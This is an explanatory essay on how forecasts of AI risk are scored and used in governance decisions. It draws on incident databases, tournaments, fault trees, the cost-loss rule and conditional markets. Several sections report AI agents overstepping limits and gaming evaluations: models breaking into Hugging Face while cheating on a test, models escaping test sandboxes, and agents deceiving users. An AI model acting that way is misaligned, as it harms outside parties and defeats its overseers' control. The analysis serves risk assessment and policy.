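Organisers sometimes limit these large penalties, but doing so can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI forecasters, shows that a log score is no longer proper if it treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%. Suppose a forecaster believes a disaster has a 0.05% chance. If it happens, she gets the same penalty for saying 0.05% as for saying zero. If it does not happen, zero scores slightly better, so she gets a better expected score by reporting zero than by reporting what she believes.

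Seismologists also have difficulty scoring forecasts of rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) uses a probability of 0.1% in its tests because that was comparable to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck. The paper suggests that the log score may be the right choice for a system that issues public alarms, since overconfidence could lead to deaths. Seismologists can test a method on many places and days, but forecasters of AI catastrophes have only one world to observe.

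The few resolved questions about serious AI incidents are weak evidence of forecasting skill. On the Metaculus question *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), 84 forecasters gave a 1% chance that people would widely blame an AI cyberattack for such a disaster before 2025. This did not happen, so a forecast of 0.1% would have scored better, whatever the true risk was.

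RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) ended with a forecast of 4% and also resolved "no". Its criteria were much easier to meet. A two-hour outage at a hospital in a G20 country could count if a state-backed group had used AI to write the phishing emails. The 4% was the crowd's last forecast, made when almost no time was left for such an attack, so it does not show how likely the 67 forecasters thought one was when the question opened six months earlier.

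### What incident databases count

Because there are few past disasters to base forecasts on, forecasters can try starting from smaller incidents. If a database records 20 incidents of some kind in two years, 10 a year is a natural base rate. This works only if the database includes the right events and a steady share of them each year.

Public databases of AI incidents count very different kinds of events. Our World in Data (2026) describes the yearly figures from the AI Incident Database as reported cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. By September 2026, the database's entry numbers had reached 1,697. Entry 1,697 is about a police officer who used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. That abuse is hardly evidence about whether an AI agent will escape its developer's control.

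The OECD's AI incident monitor, which uses news articles, listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December. A recent entry was a Dutch company's lawsuit over the data used to train ChatGPT. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Neither trend shows whether AI is becoming more dangerous, since both depend on what journalists choose to cover.

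Sorting the entries by severity would help, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has a tracker that does this. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident View* explains that a language model classifies reports from the AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit them. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers on ten incidents. Ten incidents are enough to find common mistakes but too few to show how well a model would recognise the rare severe cases.

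A rising count of reported AI incidents may reflect more harm, more AI use or better reporting. Suppose AI agents cause 100 incidents every quarter and companies disclose 20 of them. If a new law makes the companies disclose 60, the public count triples even though the actual number of incidents hasn't changed. If the number of agents then quadruples and the number of incidents doubles, the public faces twice as many incidents even though each agent causes half as many on average.

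Several changes of this kind happened in 2026. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, opened an observatory for AI loss-of-control incidents in February. *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, states that the observatory recorded 158 incidents in June and 306 in July, bringing the year's total to 1,664. A serious attack by OpenAI's agents also became public in July, which gave journalists and companies more reason to look for other cases.

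In September, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models and disclosed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Ten days later, *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relayed an Axios report of tens of thousands of incidents at several companies, most with no known harm outside the companies. A graph of these figures would show a huge increase within two months, but much of it came from a change in what people counted.

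Governments could make the figures more comparable by fixing a common threshold. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that reporting requirements are emerging, but no operational criteria exist for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Until such criteria exist, a forecast of "reported incidents" is largely a forecast of reporting practices. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026) asked forecasters to predict the OECD's count of healthcare incidents from February to May. A forecaster could predict that count very accurately by studying the news but learn little about patient safety.

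### The 2026 break-ins as a test

From July 9 to 13, 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and that the attack required at least three previously unknown security flaws. Fortune (2026) reports that the models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

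The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* describes an earlier case that year, in which Claude models broke out of supposedly sealed test environments and into three organisations as early as April. Anthropic disclosed this in late July, so an analyst who looked for cases like this in June would have found none from April, and might have taken that as mild evidence that such escapes were unlikely.

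Sources can misdate even a famous incident. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates the Hugging Face attack to July 22, nine days after it ended. A question about attacks before July 15 would resolve wrongly if it used that entry as its source. Important details came out even later. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two independent research firms published their technical accounts on August 26, and that some information remained undisclosed.

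Several public questions had covered AI break-ins in general terms. In December 2024, about three weeks before its deadline, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) showed a 5% chance of a reported case before 2025. It resolved "no". Metaculus' version with a 2033 deadline stood at 95% in October 2024. Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* showed 88% in April 2025. These forecasters were right to expect such an event, but a high probability that it would happen by 2033 gave nobody a reason to act in 2026.

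A question about timing was more useful. In July 2025, the 14 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) collectively gave a 25% chance that an AI would enter systems outside its designated environment by January 30, 2027, and a 50% chance by July 10, 2028. If the first 25% is spread evenly over time, they gave roughly a 16% chance of such an event by the time of the Hugging Face attack. The event came earlier than they expected, but not surprisingly early given those odds. With so few forecasters and one outcome, this is only weak evidence that forecasters underestimate AI, as they did when forecasting test scores.

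A simple base rate would have done about as well. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of an event next year as (past events + 1)/(years observed + 2). An analyst who counted no reported cases in 2023, 2024 and 2025 would get 1/5, or 20%, for 2026. If she started counting in 2012, she would get 1/16, or about 6%. The data don't show which starting year is right, although models in 2012 could not have carried out such an attack.

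Other forecasts look inconsistent because their questions had different criteria. In May 2025, Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025* gave a 46% chance of a cybersecurity incident that year directly attributable to a misaligned agent. In December, Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* gave only a 61% chance by 2045, but it had just three traders and required a deployed system, so a model still in testing might not count. A trader on the first market predicted that nothing would ever resolve "yes", because investigators never have proof as direct as the rules required.

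None of these questions mentioned an agent attacking an outside company during a test. A regulator could learn from their prices that break-ins were plausible, but not that someone should inspect how laboratories isolate their evaluations. Tests of the models gave a stronger warning. Epoch AI points out that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, which would take human experts several days. In another test, a model given an impossible task tried to get into the evaluation system. Epoch AI wrote its analysis the day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so hindsight may have made the evidence look clearer than it was. Epoch AI also concedes that the details would have been hard to predict.

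There was also evidence that agents would misuse such skills. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled for a report covering February and March 2026, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against users' intentions. Agents both exceeded their task and deceived someone in 25 of the cases. Eighteen of the 44 came from METR's own tests, and METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. The list is therefore evidence that such behaviour occurs, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

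The break-ins would not have counted towards LEAP's 62%, because they killed nobody and did far less than $100 billion in damage. Markets with lower thresholds give much higher probabilities. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* gave a 71% chance of an incident causing $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2030. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which had 26 traders, gave a 25% chance of a loss of control costing over $100 million that year.

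After the attack, forecasters began to ask about its details. Metaculus forecasters give a 7% chance that it will be confirmed before 2027 that the agents took the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any OpenAI system. The question would have been more valuable before July, because the answer could then have influenced how OpenAI protected its models.

### Fault trees and tournaments

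Engineers at nuclear plants and aircraft makers estimate the risk of disasters they have never seen by breaking them into steps. In a fault tree, they start from the accident, work out which failures would have to occur together, estimate the probability of each and combine those probabilities. Researchers have begun to apply similar methods to AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, models the pathways by which AI could lead to catastrophe.

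Here is an invented tree for a break-in during a batch of tests:

| Step | Probability, given the steps above |
|---|---|
| A mistake leaves a route to the internet | 10% |
| The agent goes beyond its task | 20% |
| It is skilled enough to enter an outside system | 50% |
| Nobody stops it in time | 50% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.5% chance of a break-in per batch. A laboratory that runs 100 separate batches a year would have about a 39% chance of at least one break-in. If the agent's chance of having the necessary skill were 5% instead of 50%, the yearly risk would be only about 5%. The laboratory can therefore update the tree as soon as a new model does better on hacking tests. Halving the number of open routes would cut the risk per batch as much as halving the chance that monitoring fails.

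Analysts still have to estimate the probabilities in the tree. Engineers can test thousands of valves to estimate how often one sticks, but an AI agent's behaviour may change with every new version. Analysts can also easily treat connected failures as independent. Suppose an analyst thinks an attack requires three unknown flaws and gives a model a 5% chance of finding each. If the analyst treats these as independent, the chance of finding all three is one in 8,000. But a model that can find one flaw is probably good at finding others. If its chance rises to 80% for the second and third, the chance of finding all three is 3.2%, which is 256 times as high.

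Differences at each step can multiply into a much larger disagreement about the total. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. If a catastrophe required four steps, two people would be about that far apart if one gave each step a 67% chance and the other gave each 19%. A probability tree would help them find where they disagree, but it wouldn't settle who is right. Analysts can also make almost any risk look small by adding more steps with a little doubt at each.

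A tournament is better suited to an overall question such as LEAP's, because forecasters can allow for accidents that nobody has diagrammed and for government reactions to smaller disasters. It helps an engineer much less in choosing a safeguard, since a 16% chance of major harm by 2031 does not identify the weakest safeguard. Forecasters' accuracy on questions about the next year has not yet shown whose views of distant risks to trust.

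Some forecasters already use both models and judgement. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, estimated the chance that various catastrophes would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. Its seven forecasters used the best available model where a good one existed, and otherwise took the geometric mean of their individual odds.

A laboratory could ask forecasters about each step in a tree of routes by which AI agents might break in to a system, then test the steps it can safely reproduce. If agents go beyond their task in 20% of cases where a route is open, 300 trials in a sealed copy of the network would produce about 60 such cases, enough to distinguish a forecaster who said 20% from one who said 2%. By comparison, 300 questions about accidents with a 1% chance would produce only about three events. The laboratory could then ask the more accurate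 forecasters for the chance of a break-in by any route missing from the tree, which trials cannot measure.

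## How a forecast can change a governance decision

A laboratory that learns it has a 39% chance of a break-in this year still has to decide how much to spend on preventing one. An official considering an industry-wide safeguard has the same problem on a larger scale.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

The basic rule, often called the cost-loss rule, is to act if

probability of the harm × size of the loss × share of the loss averted > cost

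Suppose an AI accident would do $100 billion in harm, and a $200 million safeguard would avert 30% of that on average. The safeguard would save an average of $30 billion if the accident happened, so it is worth buying if the probability of the accident is above $200 million divided by $30 billion, or about 0.67%.

The official only needs to know whether the probability is above or below this threshold. Two forecasters who disagree widely may therefore recommend the same choice, depending on what the safeguard costs.

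| Cost of the safeguard | Probability needed | Forecaster who says 5% | Forecaster who says 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0.67% | Buy | Buy |
| $3 billion | 10% | Don't buy | Buy |
| $10 billion | 33% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

LEAP's experts and superforecasters would disagree even less often, because their answers imply about a 16% and an 18% chance, respectively, of major harm by 2031. If such an event did $100 billion in harm, they would disagree only about safeguards costing between $4.8 billion and $5.4 billion.

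Forecasts on opposite sides of the threshold do not always justify more research either. If one forecaster says 0.5% and another says 0.8%, they disagree about whether the $200 million safeguard is worth buying, but the wrong choice would cost only about $40 million to $50 million on average. The stakes are higher if one says 0.1% and the other says 5%. An official who finds them equally credible should buy the safeguard, because the average of 2.55% is well above the threshold. If the 0.1% forecast is right, she wastes $170 million. Finding out who is right before she buys would give her a 50% chance of saving that money, so it is worth up to $85 million to her.

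*Collaborative Intelligence*, a Federation of American Scientists memo on forecasting for US intelligence agencies, quotes an estimate by Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND. Citing the cost of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, he says that a one-percentage-point improvement in the accuracy of forecasts about strategies is worth tens of billions of dollars. That is plausible for decisions of this size, but only if the extra accuracy leads somebody to choose differently.

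Adjusting a bot's forecasts can be enough to change a decision. The recalibration that turns 1% into 0.1% would reverse the decision to buy the $200 million safeguard. If a bot never forecasts below 3%, its forecasts would support buying the safeguard against every $100 billion risk on the official's list, however unlikely the risk is.

The share of the loss that the safeguard would avert is often the hardest number to estimate. If it is 3% instead of 30%, the threshold rises from 0.67% to 6.7%. Yet in most tournaments, forecasters estimate only how likely the harm is.

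The rule works best for losses that a society can absorb and average over many decisions, which is impossible with human extinction. A regulator who applies it may also overlook the option of waiting. Suppose releasing a model would bring $1 billion in benefits, with a 2% chance of $30 billion in damage. The expected gain is $400 million, so a regulator who compares only releasing and banning would allow the release. But if a $100 million test would reliably catch the dangerous case, testing first would raise the expected gain to $880 million. Testing first matters most when a company plans to publish a model's weights, because it cannot recall them afterwards.

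The rule also does not account for who benefits and who bears the risk. A release might earn $1 billion for a company's customers and shareholders while hospital patients bear most of the risk. A favourable result does not give a regulator the legal power to act, and people may reasonably want their elected representatives to decide which risks they must accept.

### What governments have done with forecasts

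The British government has run an internal forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, since April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecasting matters such as whether China would invade Taiwan. RAND reports that the tournament had 2,000 forecasters from 41 departments by the time it began comparing forecasts with a US programme.

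The best public example of its influence concerns Mozambique. In October 2020, participants' forecasts suggested that the risk of jihadist activity there was greater than officials had thought. The Economist reports that this prompted others to look more closely, and that the higher risk later proved real. This shift in officials' attention was valuable while a pandemic was taking up most of their time, but the article does not name any decision they made differently as a result.

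The American counterpart, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, has closed. It grew out of two university programmes and asked the question about state-backed cyberattacks discussed earlier. Its archive contains 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 298 scored questions, and RAND says the results helped to inform its research and policy analysis. One example in RAND's review of the programme's impact (2024) is a set of forecasts about China's ability to make advanced chipmaking tools. Researchers were comparing these with their own analysts' forecasts, and expected the results to help inform proposals on US AI strategy. For the forecasts to change a decision, someone would have to write such a proposal and an official would have to adopt it.

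Accuracy alone has not been enough to persuade intelligence agencies to use crowd forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) set out five reasons US analysts might be reluctant to use them. Analysts may doubt the forecasts' accuracy, find the websites too awkward for urgent work, distrust formulas they do not understand, or think probabilities have little place in major foreign policy decisions. The fifth reason is bureaucratic politics. *Collaborative Intelligence* blames internal politics for much of the failure of earlier attempts to bring probabilities into intelligence analysis.

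The choice of questions may also have been at fault. *Collaborative Intelligence* argues that because IARPA wanted to measure accuracy, its tournaments favoured questions that were easy to write and settle over ones that were more relevant to policy. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* suggests letting decision-makers propose several policies and asking forecasters how likely each is to succeed. It warns that forecasts may have little effect on policymakers who took no part in producing them.

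Presentation can help too. The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, ran a competition in which entrants turned its forecasts on five AI scenarios into short policy briefs. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes the intended reader as an official with 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) proposes fitting forecasts into the structured techniques that intelligence analysts already use.

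A ministry could test whether forecasts change its decisions by having officials record what they intend to do, read the forecast and then record their final decision. Better still, it could give the forecast to a randomly chosen half of the teams handling similar cases. Without such a record, it is hard to tell whether a forecast influenced a decision or was cited to justify one already made. A forecast can be useful even if the decision stays the same, since it may have confirmed that the risk was far above the threshold.

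### Forecasts in the rules for AI developers

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives forecasts a formal role. The code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The people who led the drafting of its safety chapter expected that chapter to apply to 5 to 15 companies. Each signatory must define risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability or risk, and describe the safeguards each tier would require.

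Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts. They must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

Such an estimate could change a decision, such as when to start security work. If a company expects to reach the next tier in nine months and the necessary work takes a year, it should already have started. But the provision does not specify how early companies should prepare, or require them to report how their previous estimates turned out.

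Outsiders may not be able to check the estimates either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary, defines three tiers of cyberattack capability. In the highest, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The summary gives no dates for reaching any tier. The code's drafting chairs complained that nobody at the EU's AI Office had the job of studying where the most advanced AI was heading, and they recommended a foresight unit. Without one, the office may struggle to tell whether a company made its estimate carefully or chose it for convenience.

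Developers have also used forecasts in their own rules. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists forecasting, threat modelling and tests as parts of the full evaluation that Anthropic's policy then required for its more advanced models. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy reviewed the results, but this does not show whether a forecast ever changed their minds. Alexander recalls that Google DeepMind once used superforecasters to predict the risks from one of its models, and says such exercises are rare enough to make news.

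Other forecasts have reached senior politicians without any formal role. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, but does not link any decision to it. According to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, the International AI Safety Report 2026 draws on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. The report is meant to give governments shared evidence but makes no specific policy recommendations, so any influence on a decision would be hard to trace.

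### Biological risk with and without safeguards

A forecast is easier to use if it compares what would happen with and without a policy. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters about the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports the median expert's answers:

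| Situation | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were protections against users tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Together they would cut the risk by 0.85 percentage points. If an official values each life at $10 million, an epidemic that kills 100,000 people costs $1 trillion, and the safeguards are worth up to $8.5 billion a year. The table does not show how much of this value comes from each safeguard, although different regulators may be responsible for the AI companies and the sellers of genetic material.

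The $8.5 billion also depends on AI giving people this ability. A later trial by the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the results with forecasts from 77 people. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those with only the internet to complete all three tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference of about one person. Superforecasters came closest, forecasting 16% for the AI group, while virologists expected 40%.

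After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the safeguards still removed about two-thirds of the risk, they would be worth roughly $1.4 billion a year. Even that figure is probably too high, because protections on AI models cannot prevent accidents unrelated to AI. The new evidence would change the decision if the safeguards cost $5 billion a year, but not if they cost $500 million.

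The trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not show that today's models are equally unhelpful. Forecasters in the first study had underestimated AI's progress on test scores. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A ministry relying on these forecasts would have expected the test result years too late and overestimated how much AI helped novices.

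Later forecasts give another reason to doubt the experts' conditional forecasts. The experts had said that the annual risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. After o3 passed the test, Parry and colleagues asked a new group, whose median estimate was still 0.3%. The groups and questions differed somewhat, but an official should not assume that forecasters will give the same estimate once the condition is met.

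### Economic policies and a six-week delay

For the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public about six policies. Participants estimated how each policy would affect economic growth and the share of adults who work or seek work, and said whether they supported it.

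The median economist expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on either measure, yet 62.3% supported it. A federal job guarantee had the largest forecast effect on workforce participation, but only 13.7% of economists supported it, compared with 57.1% of the public. Some economists valued unemployment insurance because it stabilises society, whatever its effect on growth. A government that chose policies by these two forecasts alone would have ignored much of what the forecasters cared about.

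Forecasters can also use a model to compare policies. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed training its next AI model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, published the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect.

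The estimate came too late to influence Anthropic's decision but could influence the next one. Amodei had also proposed that companies wait before using a new model to help build its successors. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, repeated for as long as AI progress is accelerating, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

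Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Since both analyses depend on one model, their broad agreement is not independent confirmation. Nobody will be able to check either analysis, because nobody can observe when these capabilities would have arrived without the policy.

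The comparison between policies is more useful than the exact dates. If the model underestimated every delay by half, the repeated wait would still postpone dangerous capabilities far more than the single pause. But Amodei said the pause was meant to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work could reduce the risk even if the capabilities arrived almost on schedule. The AI Futures Project campaigns for a much longer slowdown, which is a reason to check the model's assumptions as well as its results.

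### Why a conditional market can mislead

Conditional markets are another way to compare policies. Traders bet in one market on whether an incident will occur if the government adopts a policy, and in a second on whether it will occur if the government does not. The exchange cancels and refunds the trades in the market whose condition is not met. The difference between the two prices is not necessarily the effect of the policy.

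Suppose there is a 30% chance that new AI models are highly dangerous, and that a licensing rule would halve the risk of a serious incident whether or not they are. The government will probably learn how dangerous the models are before it decides. It has an 80% chance of adopting the rule if they are highly dangerous and a 10% chance if they are not.

| Risk of a serious incident | With licensing | Without licensing |
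|---|---|---|
| If danger is high | 10% | 20% |
| If danger is low | 1% | 2% |
| Accurate market price | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| If the choice had nothing to do with danger | 3.7% | 7.4% |

If the government adopts the licensing rule, there is a 77% chance that the danger is high, so an accurate price is 0.77 × 10% + 0.23 × 1%, or about 8%. If it does not, the chance of high danger is only about 9%, and the price is 3.6%. A minister who compares these prices would conclude that licensing more than doubles the risk, when the rule actually halves it. The traders' prices are accurate, but they differ because the government is more likely to adopt the rule when the danger is high.

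Many of Karger and colleagues' respondents thought that rapid AI progress would make the policies more likely, especially a basic income. If a market showed low employment conditional on a basic income, traders might expect governments to introduce one after AI had taken many jobs. The economists also put the chance of a US basic income by the end of 2026 below 1%, so an exchange would almost certainly have refunded every trade that depended on one, and few people would spend much time researching such a bet.

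### Separating the policy from the danger

As one remedy, a government could announce a 10% probability that a coin toss will decide whether it adopts the licensing rule, and the exchange would settle trades only if the coin toss decides. Because the coin toss is unrelated to the danger, accurate prices would be 3.7% and 7.4%, which show the rule's real effect.

The government would then have a 5% chance of having to do the opposite of what it thinks best. If the wrong choice costs $2 billion, the expected cost is $100 million. Traders would also get their money back nine times out of ten, so a trader who would otherwise expect to make $50 would expect only $5. That would leave even fewer traders in a market that already has few. The exchange could multiply the payouts by ten, but then somebody would have to put up more money. A minister would also find it very hard to tell the victims of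 an AI accident that a coin toss had ruled out the safeguard.

Choosing at random is easier to defend for smaller decisions, such as which laboratories to inspect first. Governments could then learn from the results without a market. However, if inspections cut a laboratory's yearly chance of an incident from 20% to 10%, researchers would need nearly 400 observations, each covering one laboratory for one year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With 15 companies, collecting these would take about 26 years.

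Another option is to make the danger a condition of the question. Traders could forecast the chance of an incident with and without licensing, given that a model has already passed a certain hacking test. In the example, the prices would be 10% with licensing and 20% without it if the test identified the danger perfectly. Real tests will miss some of what the government knows, and each extra condition leaves fewer traders in each market. The government could also publish its evidence before trading begins, though some of it may be secret.

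A simpler approach is to ask forecasters directly what effect a policy would have. Karger and colleagues told their respondents to ignore the political and other conditions under which a government might adopt each policy. Alexander suggests giving AI forecasters a similar instruction, since they have no bet to win by exploiting the wording. This avoids both the lottery and the refunds, but the answers can't be fully scored, because nobody can observe the outcome both with and without the policy. It is still the most practical method for most AI policies, provided that officials treat the answers as reasoned estimates without a track record.

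### Should AI forecasts have official weight?

The strongest practical argument for using AI forecasts is that officials could get many more of them. Alexander put a question to an AI for $8 and got an answer citing 212 sources. He estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars for a similar question. For around $8,000, a regulator could get forecasts for 1,000 versions of a licensing rule, varying the threshold, start date or exemptions. In an emergency such as the one behind June's export-control order, the regulator could have an AI forecast before human forecasters had agreed on how to word the question.

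Inexpensive forecasts would also make it easier to test a decision's assumptions. If the forecasts for 50 reasonable versions of a question were all well above the threshold, the official could stop arguing about the wording, though she should not count them as 50 independent opinions.

Alexander argues that the public may accept an exact probability more readily from a machine than from a person, but his own experience suggests otherwise. He asked two AI systems how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI development, with technical checks on data centres. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. His movement has put much of its money and effort into such a treaty, and he did not change his mind, reasoning that the question was too unusual for the systems to answer well. He may be right, but officials could dismiss any forecast they dislike on the same grounds. A 1%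 chance is also not by itself a reason to give up, because under the cost-loss rule the campaign is worthwhile if it raises that chance enough, given what the treaty would achieve.

A probability without a good explanation is a weak basis for restricting a company, because the company may challenge the decision in court and a judge will want reasons. AI systems can write plausible explanations, but these may not describe what produced the forecast. A regulator could test an explanation by removing the evidence it relies on and running the system again. For example, if a forecast of 9% doesn't change when a supposedly decisive test result is removed, the explanation is probably wrong.

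Official use of the forecasts would also give people a reason to influence the system. A company that wanted a lower forecast could publish many reassuring articles online for the AI to find when it searches. Harford worries about the power of the large companies that control these systems, and notes that people often make predictions to shape the future. The conflicts of interest described earlier would matter more if a forecast could trigger a legal restriction.

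Economic forecasting offers a model of accountability. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility produces the government's official economic and fiscal forecasts twice a year and reviews its errors in publications such as its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). The Bank of England's *Learning from forecast errors* describes how the bank evaluates its own forecasts. Parliament can question the people responsible for these forecasts. A company that supplies AI forecasts, however, might replace the model before anyone knows whether its forecasts were right. A ministry would therefore need to keep the version, prompt and evidence behind each forecast, publish scores across all its questions, and name an official who answers for how the ministry used the forecasts.

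The official making the decision should be free to reject a forecast, but should have to record why. Otherwise she can blame the AI forecaster for any decision that follows its forecast, and will fear being blamed for rejecting one. An automatic rule is easier to defend for a minor, reversible step, such as starting a review when a forecast probability exceeds 1%, than for banning a model.

Harford argues that officials learn from making forecasts, because it makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together. He cites research by Tetlock and colleagues which found that taking part in tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Officials who only read an AI's forecast would miss these benefits, but they could get some of them by writing down their own forecast and reasons before reading it.

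An official forecast can change the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose a laboratory has a 10% chance of a serious break-in, and the government will order repairs that cut this to 2% if the official forecast is above 5%. Any published forecast will then be wrong, because a forecast above 5% leads to repairs and a true risk of 2%, while a forecast of 5% or less leaves the risk at 10%.

Scoring makes this problem worse. If a forecaster warns of a 10% risk of a break-in and the government makes repairs in response, the break-in will probably not happen, and the forecaster will usually get a worse Brier score than one who said 2%. An AI system trained on such outcomes could learn to give fewer warnings. Forecasters should therefore publish two probabilities, in this case 10% without repairs and 2% with them, and the organisers should score only the one that matches what the government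 did.
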